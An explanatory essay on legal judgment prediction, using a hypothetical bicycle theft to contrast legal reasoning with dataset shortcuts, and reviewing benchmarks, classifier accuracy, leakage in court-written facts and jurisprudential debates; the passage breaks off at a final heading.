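# Legal reasoning or dataset statistics: what language-processing models do with facts, statutes and evidence

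## What deciding a case requires and how a model can be tested for it

Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a court's outcome from a text that describes the case. Researchers have built models for it on Chinese criminal judgments, decisions of the European Court of Human Rights and the records of many national courts, and the models often agree with the judges in a large majority of cases. The meaning of this agreement is disputed. A model might reach the court's answer by applying law to facts, or by using patterns in how courts write, select and publish judgments that happen to correlate with who wins. Telling these explanations apart requires a fairly concrete account of what a court does, what a model learns from decided cases, and which experiments could distinguish the two.

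### A stolen bicycle, from evidence to reasons

Suppose a man named Harker takes an unlocked bicycle from the rack outside his office. It belongs to Pell, who works on another floor. Harker rides it for five weeks, sprays it green, and gives it back when the police call. He tells them that he only borrowed it and that Pell would not have minded. The prosecutor charges him with theft under English law.

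At the start of the trial the jury knows none of this. It hears evidence: a camera recording, a receipt for spray paint, Pell's testimony that she never lent him anything, and Harker's own account. From the evidence the jurors make findings of fact, for example that Harker took the bicycle, and that he did or did not believe Pell would agree. English judges tell jurors to convict only if they are "sure", but the *New Law Journal*, a magazine for lawyers, reports survey evidence that jurors may take this to mean "absolutely certain". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the parties in most cases agree about the law and disagree about who did what, when and to whom. Prediction research mostly skips fact-finding. Models typically start from facts that the evidence has already established, as *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and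 colleagues, 2024) points out.

Then comes the law. Under section 1 of the Theft Act 1968, a person commits theft by dishonestly appropriating another's property while intending to deprive the owner of it permanently. Lawyers split such a rule into elements, the conditions that the law requires for an outcome. Here there are five:

theft = dishonesty AND appropriation AND property AND belonging to another AND intention to deprive permanently

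The "and" means that the statute governs only if the court establishes every element. Strong proof of four elements does not make up for weak proof of the fifth. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases for comparing models) that covers the whole path from evidence to judgment, rests on the same principle. The bicycle is property, it belongs to Pell, and Harker appropriated it by riding it away as if he owned it, so his case depends on dishonesty and intention.

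Once the facts are found and nobody disputes the rule's wording, the answer follows by deduction, so it must be true if the findings and the rule are true. Exceptions complicate this. Under section 2, Harker was not dishonest if he took the bicycle believing that Pell would have consented had she known. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024) describes legal rules as IF-THEN statements that are defeasible, meaning that an exception or a conflicting superior rule can defeat a conclusion the rule seems to support. Programmers have hand-coded statutes as logic programs since the 1980s, and exceptions were among their main difficulties.

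Parliament also made some facts irrelevant. Under section 1(2), it makes no difference whether Harker took the bicycle for gain, so changing that detail in a test should not change the model's verdict.

Deduction cannot decide a case when the law's wording does not clearly cover or exclude the facts. Harker returned the bicycle, which suggests that he never meant to keep it. But under section 6, a borrowing can count as an intention to deprive permanently if its length and circumstances make it "equivalent to an outright taking or disposal", and that phrase does not settle whether five weeks and a coat of green paint are enough. Lawyers call this open texture, meaning that the wording covers some cases clearly and leaves others undecided. The word "dishonestly" is also open-textured. According to the UKSC Blog, the UK Supreme Court held in a 2017 case about cheating at cards that the fact-finder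 must first establish what the person actually knew or believed, and then judge the conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people, whether or not the person realised that those standards condemned it.

Courts often deal with such words by comparing cases. For example, one court might have convicted a borrower who kept a motorcycle for three months and filed off its serial number, while another acquitted a borrower who kept a bicycle for four days and left a note. Harker disguised what he took, like the first borrower, and left no note, but he kept it for weeks, not months. Each of these is a factor, a recurring fact pattern that favours one side without deciding the case alone. All the elements of an offence must be met, whereas factors can favour opposite sides, so the court has to weigh them.

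HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley built for American trade-secrets law, turned this into an exchange of three moves, which Santosh and colleagues set out. One side cites the earlier case that shares the most factors with the present one. The opponent answers with a factor present in only one of the two cases, and cites a counterexample. The first side then explains why the counterexample differs. A later court may also decline to follow a precedent by adding a condition to the earlier ruling, provided it keeps the old conditions and the narrower ruling still supports the old result. Common-law courts such as England's compare facts in detail, while civil-law courts in continental Europe mostly work from codes and from short interpretive rules that commentators draw from important decisions. A model's success on Chinese criminal charges is therefore rather weak evidence that it can argue from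 precedent.

Finally, the court gives reasons. A common-law judgment normally recites the facts, identifies the disputed legal issue, reasons about it, states a ruling and announces the result. The same result can rest on different rationales, meaning the rules or reasons that justify it. An appeal court could clear Harker either because he believed Pell would agree or because five weeks is too short to equal an outright taking. The outcome label is "not guilty" either way, but only the second rationale would help a later defendant who borrowed a bicycle for five weeks knowing that the owner would object.

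### What a model learns from decided cases

An outcome classifier is a model trained on past cases to map a case text to an outcome label. Engineers collect texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with known outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and choose a function $f$ with many adjustable numbers, often millions. They repeatedly adjust those numbers to reduce the average penalty for wrong answers on the examples, then measure how often $f(x)$ matches the court's decision on cases they held back. The procedure does not refer to elements, exceptions or precedents. If dishonesty separates convictions from acquittals and the text contains signs of it, the fitted function may come to depend on those signs, but it will depend just as readily on anything else that separates the two outcomes.

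Suppose the police at railway stations have a camera over every bicycle rack and bring only the cases they can prove. Nearly every judgment containing the word "station" then ends in conviction, so a classifier that answers "guilty" whenever that word appears will be right about nearly all station thefts. The word is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but is not a legal reason for the outcome. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts more generally as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions.

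Testing on held-back cases from the same collection does not expose the station shortcut, because those cases contain the same pattern. The test needs cases where the pattern no longer holds, such as cases from another period. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, trained classifiers on Ukrainian decisions from one of three periods (2008–2013, 2014–2021 and 2022–2026) and tested each on all three. Performance fell severely on decisions from later periods, a loss that the usual random split into training and test cases conceals. Law and caseloads also change over the years, so the fall does not by itself show that the models used shortcuts. It does show that a score on one collection may not hold for another.

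A language model is a large model trained to continue text. It can answer a legal question when prompted and write out reasons, which an outcome classifier cannot. It needs no specific training on bicycle cases. It also isn't limited to a fixed list of labels, so it can produce law that does not exist. In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a test of Taiwanese law, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on nearly every measure of judgment prediction but still had an error rate of 0.24 for citing non-existent statutes. Classifiers can still predict better on a narrow task. In *PROSLEX* (2026), which uses Indian cases, classifiers trained for the task picked the applicable sections of the penal code more reliably than language models working from a prompt alone, while GPT-4 did well when the task also required explanations. Written reasons give the tester more to examine, though one would also expect fluent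 analysis from a model trained on a great deal of legal prose.

### What a score means

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the court's. It means little without the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common outcome. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model agreed with the Court in 77% or 82% of them, depending on the instructions. The Court had found a violation in 77%, so always answering "violation" would match the model's lower score and fall one case short of its higher score.

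Macro-F1 makes this visible. For each outcome, precision is the share of the model's answers of that kind that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases of that kind that the model finds. F1 combines them:

$F_1 = \dfrac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each outcome, so rare outcomes count as much as common ones. If 77 of 100 cases end in a violation, a model that always answers "violation" has an accuracy of 77%. Its F1 is 0.87 for "violation" (precision 0.77, recall 1) and 0 for "no violation", which it never predicts. Its macro-F1 is therefore about 0.44.

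A model that got 60 of the 77 violations and 15 of the 23 other cases right would have an accuracy of 75%, below the baseline, but a macro-F1 of about 0.69, because it has some ability to tell the two outcomes apart. How it does so cannot be determined from either number, and the station shortcut would raise both.

### Four tests

The direct way to find out what a model's answer depends on is to change the case and see whether the answer changes. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this. Let $x$ be a case, $x'$ an edited version, and $f(x)$ the model's answer to $x$. If the edit changes only legally irrelevant details, a sound model should give $f(x') = f(x)$. If it changes something material, $f(x')$ should equal the new correct answer.

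The *changed-fact test* covers the material edits. Suppose Pell had told Harker the week before that he could take the bicycle whenever he liked. The verdict would have to change, even if the rest of the story stayed word for word the same. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built 11,478 such pairs from Chinese criminal cases. The two texts in each pair share a charge and nearly all their facts but differ in one decisive condition. A model that relies on the general look of a case will therefore give both the same answer and get one wrong.

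The *irrelevant-detail test*, the counterpart, changes details that should not affect the outcome, such as whether Harker took the bicycle for gain, his sex, his wealth or the order in which the text tells the story. Testers can apply it to classifiers without reading any explanation. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes a procedure that replaces a defendant's recorded race with every other value in the data, measures how much the predicted probabilities change, and compares that change with the effect of a legally relevant feature such as the number of prior cases.

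A model that applies a statute should change its answers when the text changes. In the *new-rule test* the tester supplies a rule that the model has not seen. For example, if Parliament struck the word "permanently" out of section 1, Harker's return of the bicycle would no longer help him. A function fitted to judgments under the old Act cannot respond to the amendment unless it takes the rule as an input. According to *CALRK-Bench* (2026), most legal benchmarks assume a fixed governing rule and so don't test for this. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does, using 31 types of revision that widen or narrow an offence, add or remove a condition, or alter the sentence. The models were reliable when a revision should have left the outcome unchanged and much weaker when it should have changed it. They also handled explicit changes better than implicit rewordings, which Han and colleagues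 take as a sign that the models may be matching keywords.

The *stated-reasons test* asks whether the reasons a model writes down are the ones that produced its answer. It is the hardest test to run because the text of an answer doesn't show what caused it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) held the facts of each case fixed and changed the legal authority in the question, for instance from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (private life) to Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment). The seven models tested named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of answers, but on the human-rights and US Supreme Court cases the verdict changed with the authority only 30% to 77% of the time. An unchanged verdict is not always a fault, because half the sampled cases were negative to begin with and a careful judge would often answer "no violation" under both articles.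 Still, a correct citation is weak evidence that the verdict rests on the cited authority.

A program can pass one of these tests and fail another. One that always answers "guilty" is never swayed by irrelevant details, but it fails whenever a changed fact should lead to an acquittal. An erratic program that changes its answer after almost any edit can score well on changed facts. Something like this may explain the results of Chen and colleagues for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They measured "change alignment" as the share of material edits after which the answer changed at all, and the model scored 0.74. When they added misleading but legally irrelevant material, such as references to inapplicable statutes, its answer stayed the same in only 6% of cases. These additions were deliberate attacks, and so a harsher test than changing a colour or name, but the model's sensitivity to them makes the 0.74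 weak evidence that it recognises which facts matter.

The gap was even larger for the two language models that Wang and colleagues trained on their matched pairs. The models were right about 99% of the time on new pairs of the same kind. The researchers then took cases from other collections and removed evidence in steps, down to a bare accusation, and accuracy fell to about 50%. Half of these texts did support the charge, so always answering "established" would also score 50%, and the models found the charge established in over 94% of the texts that did not support it. They had learned to spot the kind of edit used in the pairs, or something close to it, but had not learned that a charge needs support.

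A model can answer questions about the law correctly and still apply the wrong law to a case. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models whether given provisions came from China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, or from the statutes it replaced. The models answered 88% to 100% of the questions correctly. They then had to pick the provisions that governed real disputes. They scored above 0.70 where the new code applied but below 0.25 where the events fell under the older law, mostly because they cited the new code anyway.

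## Court-outcome classifiers, their accuracy and what it was taken to show

The argument about legal reasoning started with accuracy figures from court-outcome classifiers, which are older than these language models. Researchers built most of the classifiers between 2016 and 2021, using roughly the same procedure.

### From published judgments to a test score

Building a court-outcome classifier starts with collecting decided cases from a public database. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) used HUDOC, that court's own database. *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) used China Judgments Online. *ILDC for CJPE* (Malik, Sanjay and colleagues, 2021) took Indian Supreme Court decisions from the website Indian Kanoon.

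Next the builder extracts the fact description from each judgment. Judgments of the European Court follow a fixed order (procedure, facts, law, and the operative provisions, which announce the result), so searching for the headings is enough to separate the parts. Indian Supreme Court judgments have no such order, so Malik and colleagues kept nearly the whole text and deleted the opening details and the closing part that states the decision. The builder then finds the result with a similar search and turns it into a label, such as "violation" or "appeal accepted".

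The datasets leave out many cases. Xiao and colleagues started from 5,730,302 Chinese criminal documents and kept 2,676,075 cases. They dropped every case with more than one defendant and every charge that occurred fewer than 30 times. Aletras and colleagues kept only judgments in English, then randomly discarded cases from the larger outcome group until violations made up half of the cases under each article of the Convention. Balancing makes the score easy to interpret, since guessing gets 50%, but the Court's real caseload isn't balanced.

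Finally, the builder decides which cases to hold back for testing. Aletras and colleagues had only 584 cases, so they trained on nine tenths and tested on the rest, repeating this ten times so that every case was tested once. Xiao and colleagues split their cases at random. Malik and colleagues did the same because they wanted a system that works for the law of any period. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, trained and tuned on European cases up to 2013 and tested on cases from 2014 to 2018. Testing on later cases is closer to forecasting, and it seems harder, judging by how far the performance of Ovcharov's Ukrainian classifiers fell on later decisions. According to *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018), the second stage of a competition on the Chinese data went further and used 35,922 new judgments that the organisers collected only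 after the teams had confirmed their final models.

### What a linear classifier computes

Aletras and colleagues used a linear classifier, which is about the simplest model that can do the job. It turns a text into a list of numbers $x$, one for each phrase on a fixed list, recording how often the phrase occurs. Each phrase has a weight, and the classifier adds up the weighted counts and a constant $b$:

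$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_mx_m + b$

A positive score means "violation" and a negative one "no violation". Training consists of finding weights that put the training cases on the right side of zero, as far as possible. Here is a toy version for Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), with three phrases, invented weights and $b = -0.5$:

| Text | "police officer" (+0.9) | "beaten" (+0.7) | "life sentence" (−1.4) | Score |
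|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant was beaten by a police officer. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1, violation |
| The applicant had beaten a police officer. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1, violation |
| The applicant, who was serving a life sentence, was beaten by a police officer. | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.3, no violation |

The first two texts describe opposite events and get the same score. The third gets the wrong answer, because a life sentence does not permit anyone to beat a prisoner. The classifier counts phrases and has no representation of who did what to whom. A high count for one phrase can make up for the absence of another, whereas an offence requires all of its elements.

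Counting longer phrases helps less than one might expect. Aletras and colleagues counted sequences of up to four words and kept the 2,000 most frequent, but they first deleted very common words such as "was", "by", "had" and "a". The first two sentences then both become "applicant beaten police officer". Even without the deletion, the classifier would have only two different strings, each with its own weight.

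The real weights resemble the invented ones. Aletras and colleagues also grouped phrases that occur in the same cases into topics. For Article 3, a topic containing "police officer", "ill treatment" and "beaten" had a weight of +10.2, and one containing "sentence", "life" and "imprisonment" had a weight of −17.4. The negative weight agrees with the Court's case law, under which a long prison sentence does not normally violate Article 3. The weight therefore reflected a legal regularity, but the classifier had no access to the rule behind it and would apply the weight wherever the words appeared.

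### Transformers and the length of judgments

Later classifiers mostly use a transformer, a neural network that computes a list of numbers for each word from the words around it, so "beaten" can be represented differently in "was beaten by" and "had beaten". The best-known transformer for classification is BERT, which was first trained on a large body of general text. Builders of outcome classifiers add one output layer to BERT and adjust the whole network on labelled cases. Legal-BERT is a version first trained on legal text, so it has already learned some legal vocabulary. What it learned is partly specific to the jurisdictions that text came from. *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) reports that Legal-BERT and a similar model, CaseLawBERT, both predicted Indian Supreme Court outcomes better after further training on Indian legal text.

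A transformer can in principle represent who beat whom, though its training does not require it to use this.

Judgments are also too long for BERT, which reads at most 512 word pieces. The fact descriptions in the test set of Chalkidis and colleagues average about 2,600 words. When they cut the text off at the limit, BERT's macro-F1 was 0.17, against 0.40 for always answering "violation". Its average recall was exactly 50%, which is what a model gets by giving every case the same answer. In their alternative, HIER-BERT, BERT turns each paragraph of the facts into a separate summary vector, and a second layer weighs these vectors and combines them into one for the case. Malik and colleagues did something similar with XLNet, another transformer. They cut each judgment into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and passed the chunk vectors in order to a second network,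 which raised accuracy from 70% to 78%. When a transformer could read only one part of a judgment, the last 512 tokens, where the rationale usually appears, worked best.

### The best-known results

*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) describes a well-known predictor that uses no case text. It uses a database in which experts have coded each US Supreme Court case by features including the legal issue, the court it came from and the direction of the lower court's decision. It also uses measures of each justice's record, such as how often he or she had voted to reverse. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees trained on random portions of the data. For each term of the Court, it uses only information from earlier terms, apart from the time a pending case had been waiting since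 oral argument.

| Study | Cases | Input | Baseline | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletras and colleagues | 584, European Court of Human Rights | Parts of the judgment | 50% accuracy (guessing) | 79% accuracy |
| Katz and colleagues | About 28,000, US Supreme Court, 1816–2015 | Coded case data | 67.5% accuracy (commoner outcome of the last ten terms) | 70.2% accuracy |
| Xiao and colleagues | 2,676,075, Chinese criminal courts | Fact description | None given | 97.6% accuracy on the charge |
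| Chalkidis and colleagues | About 11,500, European Court of Human Rights | Fact description | 0.40 macro-F1 (majority) | 0.82 macro-F1 |
| Malik and colleagues | 34,816, Supreme Court of India | Judgment without the decision | About 50% accuracy (majority) | 78% accuracy |

The scores are not comparable, and the highest is probably the least impressive. Ten of the 202 Chinese charges cover 79% of the cases, so a model can reach a very high accuracy while ignoring most of the charges. The neural network that reached 97.6% accuracy had a macro-recall of 21.4%, meaning that on average it found about a fifth of the cases under each charge. A model that recognised 43 charges perfectly and never named the other 159 would have about the same macro-recall. A linear classifier on weighted words had a lower accuracy, 94.0%, but a macro-recall of 56.2%. The labels in this dataset are the law article,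 the charge and the prison term, not "guilty" or "not guilty".

Katz and colleagues' model beat their baseline on case outcomes by only 2.7 percentage points, but the baseline had an unfair advantage because they chose its ten-term memory after seeing that this length worked best. Over the last century the gain was nearly 5 points. It dipped under Chief Justice Roberts, when the model also did less well against the rule "always guess reverse". The model beat a sensible baseline over two centuries without using statutes, precedents or arguments, so beating a baseline can't by itself show that a model applies law.

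The European results support the same conclusion. The linear classifier that Chalkidis and colleagues ran for comparison reached a macro-F1 of 0.72, so counting phrases was enough to get about three quarters of HIER-BERT's improvement over the majority baseline. Identifying which article the state had violated was much harder than predicting whether it had violated any. HIER-BERT's F1 pooled over all the articles was 0.60, and no model got above 0.11 on articles with fewer than 50 training cases. A court finds a violation only by finding that a particular article was violated, so a model that can predict violations should ideally be able to identify the article too, though a task with 66 possible labels also leaves more ways to be wrong.

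Malik and colleagues, unusually, compared their models with people. Five legal experts, a law professor and his students, read 56 of the test cases and predicted the result. They were right in 89% to 98% of them, and 94% on average, while the best model was right in 78% of the full test set of 1,517. Both the experts and the model had read the judgment up to the point where the court announces its decision, including much of the court's analysis, so the experts' 94% measures how well a lawyer can infer the result from the judge's own reasons, not how well one can forecast it. Some of the experts' errors came from the wording of the judgment. In a case from 1962, one sentence seems to say that the Court had accepted the appeal, but it refers to an earlier appeal that the present one asked the Court to review.

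*Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) later used the same collection but gave the models the facts, statutes and precedents extracted from each judgment instead of the whole text. Scores have also risen. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) reports an F1 of about 0.90 on judgment prediction for INLegalLlama, a language model further trained on Indian legal documents, but adds that no existing Indian system checks whether the reasoning it generates can be traced to real precedents.

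### Facts against law

Aletras and colleagues trained separate classifiers on different parts of the judgments. Average accuracy was 76% using the part that recounts the circumstances of the case and 62% using the part with the legal arguments. The researchers took this as some support for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case because legal rules often fail to settle it. The opposing view, legal formalism, holds that judges decide by applying rules to facts.

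The comparison is weak evidence. Of the 584 cases, 360 had no law section. Aletras and colleagues explain that this happens when the Court declares a case inadmissible, which counts as "no violation". But only 292 cases in the set were non-violations, so at least 68 cases with a violation must have lacked the section too. A classifier that has no text to read in most cases will do badly, whatever the judges base their decisions on. Aletras and colleagues also say that the missing sections seriously weaken the comparison, and that the Court's account of the circumstances is not a neutral statement of the facts.

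Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, add that the data favoured realism from the start. Most applications fail the admissibility rules, which are themselves law, so most cases decided by law alone had been excluded before anyone trained a classifier. They also find the conclusion trivial, since a court whose decisions did not depend on the facts would be lawless. This seems right, because formalism also implies that facts predict outcomes. Harker's return of the bicycle matters because the Theft Act requires an intention to deprive permanently.

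### Whether law is prediction

The missing rules would matter much less under an old theory of law. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes described a bad man who cares nothing for morals or legal theory and only wants to know what the courts are likely to do to him. Holmes largely shared the bad man's view, and by the law he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact" (reprinted by the Federalist Society). If Holmes was right, a program that predicts court decisions well would seem to know the law.

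But Holmes's bad man wants a prediction before he acts. Harker, looking at an unlocked bicycle, would want to know how the verdict changes if he keeps it for two days or five weeks, and if he leaves a note or paints it. He needs predictions for cases that differ in one fact, most of which no court will ever hear. Unlike a score on decided cases, the changed-fact test measures how well a model makes such predictions. Holmes's definition also does not specify how to make the prediction, and where a statute is clear, the obvious way is to apply it.

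The theory describes judges less well. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1961 that it leaves out people who treat legal rules as something they ought to follow. A judge has to treat them that way. She can't decide whether five weeks and a coat of paint are "equivalent to an outright taking" by predicting her own ruling.

Pasquale and Cashwell similarly criticize the software as a jurisprudence of behaviorism, after the school of psychology that treated the mind as a black box turning inputs into outputs. A forecaster with records of 10,000 storms may predict the next storm's track better than a trained meteorologist without them. Prediction research treats judges like storms, even though judges owe people reasons. When a government lawyer in Wisconsin defended opaque sentencing software by saying that a judge's head is also a black box, Pasquale and Cashwell answered that a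 judge must explain an important decision and that people can question and rebuke her for it.

Some of their arguments are better than others. They suggest that with enough measurements of the judges' lives, down to the size of their shirt buttons, one could find some cluster that raises accuracy from 50% to 79%. That is true for the cases used to find the cluster. But a chance pattern should give only about 50% accuracy on held-out cases, and Aletras and colleagues did test on held-out cases. The objection is much stronger against shortcuts that hold throughout the collection. One of the most predictive topics for Article 8 (private and family life) contained the words "son", "body", "result" and "russian". A system that relied on it might prefer sons to daughters, or Russians to Poles.

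Aletras and colleagues proposed that the European Court of Human Rights could use such a system to bring forward applications in which a violation looks likely. By the figures they cite, the Court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications in 2015 and delivered 891 judgments on the merits. Suppose that one application in a hundred deserves a finding of violation and, generously, that the classifier would be right 79% of the time about good and bad applications alike. Out of 10,000 applications, it would flag 79 of the 100 good ones and 2,079 of the 9,900 others, so fewer than 4% of the flagged applications would be good. Reading the flagged applications first would still be better than reading them all in random order, but 21 good applications would go to the back of the queue for no reason that anyone could check.

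The two sides agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. In the press announcement, *AI predicts outcomes of human rights trials* (2016), the researchers said they did not see AI replacing judges or lawyers. Slides about the study on the Council of Europe's website list its limitations, including that such models learn correlations and existing biases and do not understand meaning.

### What a judge could learn from a prediction

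In *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, Bex and Prakken (2021) consider a program whose predictions of "guilty" were right 80% of the time in testing. They ask whether a judge, seeing the program predict "guilty" for a defendant, can conclude that there is an 80% chance that a competent colleague would convict.

The judge would first have to assume that the 80% figure holds for future cases. It does so only if judges go on deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the program got its test answers for the right reasons. Even then, 80% describes a whole class of cases, and the judge knows much more about Harker's case than that it belongs to that class. If 60 of every 100 cases are clear and the program gets them all right, while the other 40 are hard and it gets half of them right, its overall accuracy is 80%, but its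 chance of being right is 100% in a clear case and 50% in a hard one. The judge must study the case to find out which kind it is, and Bex and Prakken argue that she can then ignore the prediction.

The last step goes a little too far. A judge who has studied the case and is still unsure might learn something from a program that does better than chance on hard cases, much as she might from a colleague's unexplained vote. But the argument shows that she can't read the program's test score as the probability that its prediction is right in her own case, or treat the predicted outcome as a default she may depart from only in special circumstances.

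They also reject the comparison with medicine, where doctors use programs that recognise skin cancer better than they do. Examining the cells under a microscope settles whether a patient has cancer, so the doctor's and the program's diagnoses can both be checked against the result. An outcome classifier is checked against what a court decided. Courts make mistakes, and a program that predicts a mistaken judgment is still scored as correct.

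Bex and Prakken argue that a predictor can help a judge only through the legal explanation that comes with its prediction. The judge should assess that explanation on its content, as she would a journal article, and disregard the program's score. This rules out models like that of Katz and colleagues, whose features have nothing to do with the merits, and classifiers trained on raw text, because nobody can tell whether their predictions rest on legal grounds. It leaves programs in the tradition of HYPO, which work from legally relevant factors and have reached accuracies of up to 88% and 92% on American trade-secrets cases. Bex and Prakken still want legal experts to rate these programs' explanations in experiments, since a good prediction score does not guarantee a good explanation. The Indian data support their doubts about text classifiers. Malik and colleagues extracted the sentences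 that most affected their best model's predictions, and these overlapped much less with the sentences experts chose than the experts' choices did with one another.

### Prediction without reasons

The best case for using a prediction alone is for people who have a financial stake in cases they don't decide. In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken accept that a gambler who bets on judgments may do well to use a predictor.

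Suppose a company can fund 200 lawsuits at £30,000 each and receives £100,000 for each one the claimant wins. If 30% of the claims succeed, the company breaks even. Now suppose a predictor can sort the claims into 100 with a 50% chance of success and 100 with a 10% chance. Funding only the first group costs £3 million and brings in £5 million on average. The company makes an average profit of £2 million, and it would make no more if the predictor also gave reasons. The company can also use information that would be improper in court. The legal experts who worked with Malik and colleagues said that a judge's identity can be a strong indicator of the outcome, and that the models might have been more accurate if the team had not removed the names.

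Pasquale and Cashwell's worries about the consequences of prediction apply here. Richer litigants can buy better predictions. If lawyers turn down the kinds of claim that past judges disfavoured, those claims will not reach a judge who might see them differently. Pasquale and Cashwell's demand for reasons has little force here, because an investor doesn't owe the parties an explanation.

Bex and Prakken concede that they would have no objection in principle to a court reasoning like the investor if the aim were to minimise wrong decisions in the long run and research showed that judges made fewer mistakes by following a program. Banks already treat loan applicants this way. But legal procedure mostly aims at justice in the individual case, and counting mistakes would require some standard of a right decision other than what courts have decided.

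The investor's argument holds only for a predictor that gives reliable odds on the claims people bring to a lawyer, many of which will settle or fail before judgment. The text classifiers gave yes-or-no answers about cases that had reached a published decision. The predictor must also use only information available before the case is decided. Katz and colleagues designed their model to do this, but the text classifiers took their input from the judgments, which an investor cannot read until the case is over.

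## Facts written after the outcome was known

The judge writes the fact description after deciding who should win, so the description may contain leakage even if it omits the formal result. Leakage is information about the outcome in the input that would not exist before the decision.

### How a statement of facts gives the result away

Suppose a judge had tried Harker without a jury and had to write up the facts. If she convicted him, she might write that he took the bicycle without asking, sprayed it green and kept it until the police called. If she acquitted him, she might write that he borrowed a colleague's bicycle, believing the colleague would not mind, rode it for some weeks and gave it back on request. Most readers could guess the verdict from either account, though neither states it.

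Nobody had the judgment's account of the facts before the trial. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) explain in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that each side starts with its own version and revises it to answer the other's, and that witnesses may testify to something different from what they said earlier. The court then decides which version to accept and reports only the facts that bear on the rules it considers relevant. In *Does Lawyering Matter?*, Tippett, Alexander and colleagues (2022) report that critics describe published facts as "highly selective summaries" that decision-makers write to fit the decision.

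Leakage is not always a shortcut. The phrase "the claimant failed to establish" only restates the result, but the finding that Harker believed Pell would not mind is a legal reason to acquit him under section 2 of the Theft Act. That finding is still leakage, because the trial had to settle what he believed. A model that answers "not guilty" because of it may be applying the law correctly, but it could not have helped Harker's lawyer before the trial.

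Some leakage is much cruder. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested nine language models on decisions from national court registries and took the correct answers from the registries' own data fields. One task was to tell Dutch judgments from advisory opinions. A simple program that searched the first 1,500 characters of each document for the names of the possible answers was right 96% of the time, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 50% of the time. When Ovcharov replaced those names with a neutral marker, Qwen3 32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 52.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy barely fell, apparently because the metadata still named the office that writes the advisory opinions.

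### Identifying, categorising and forecasting

Masha Medvedeva and co-authors suggested that researchers stop calling all such work "prediction" and distinguish three tasks. Outcome identification means finding the result in a text that states it, such as a complete judgment. Outcome-based categorisation means sorting judgments by result using only the parts that do not state it, such as the fact description. Outcome forecasting means working out the result from material that existed before the court decided. By these definitions, Katz and colleagues forecast decisions and Chalkidis and colleagues categorised them.

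A model meant to categorise judgments by outcome can end up identifying outcomes that its input already reveals. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues reported that the input used by Aletras and colleagues still included arguments of the Court that referred to the outcome. A later classifier without this fault averaged 75% accuracy over nine articles of the Convention, compared with the 79% reported by Aletras and colleagues.

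Accuracy can differ greatly between tasks. Octavia-Maria Şulea and co-authors reached 99% on decisions of the French supreme court, but they gave their model the entire case description. Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022) think in *ClassActionPrediction* that this may explain the score. When Ovcharov gave language models only the facts section of French decisions, nearly all from the same court, the best model picked the right outcome in 44% of cases, compared with 32% for always giving the most common outcome. Leakage accounts for only part of the gap, since Şulea and co-authors trained their model on French cases and the language models had no such training. The court also reviews how lower courts applied the law, so the facts alone are weak evidence of whether it will overturn a decision.

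Medvedeva and McBride checked 171 papers, published between 2014 and August 2023, that aimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 of them, about 7%, used data suitable for forecasting, and only seven of those 12 used text. Three more might qualify, but their data are private. The 12 papers covered nine courts and reported scores between 56% and 79%, while many of the others reported more than 90%. Medvedeva and McBride think models can still be trained on judgments, as long as they are tested on material from before the decision. The 7% is based on the papers' own descriptions of their data and doesn't show how much leakage raised any particular score.

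A model's failure to forecast outcomes also doesn't settle whether it applies law. A judge applies the Theft Act to the facts as she has found them, so a fair test of that step would give a model the same findings. But the result has already influenced how those findings are worded. Medvedeva and colleagues see categorisation as a useful way to learn which facts and arguments go with which results. If the wording produces the score, however, we mostly learn how judges write after deciding a case.

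### Two hundred phrases from the Employment Tribunal

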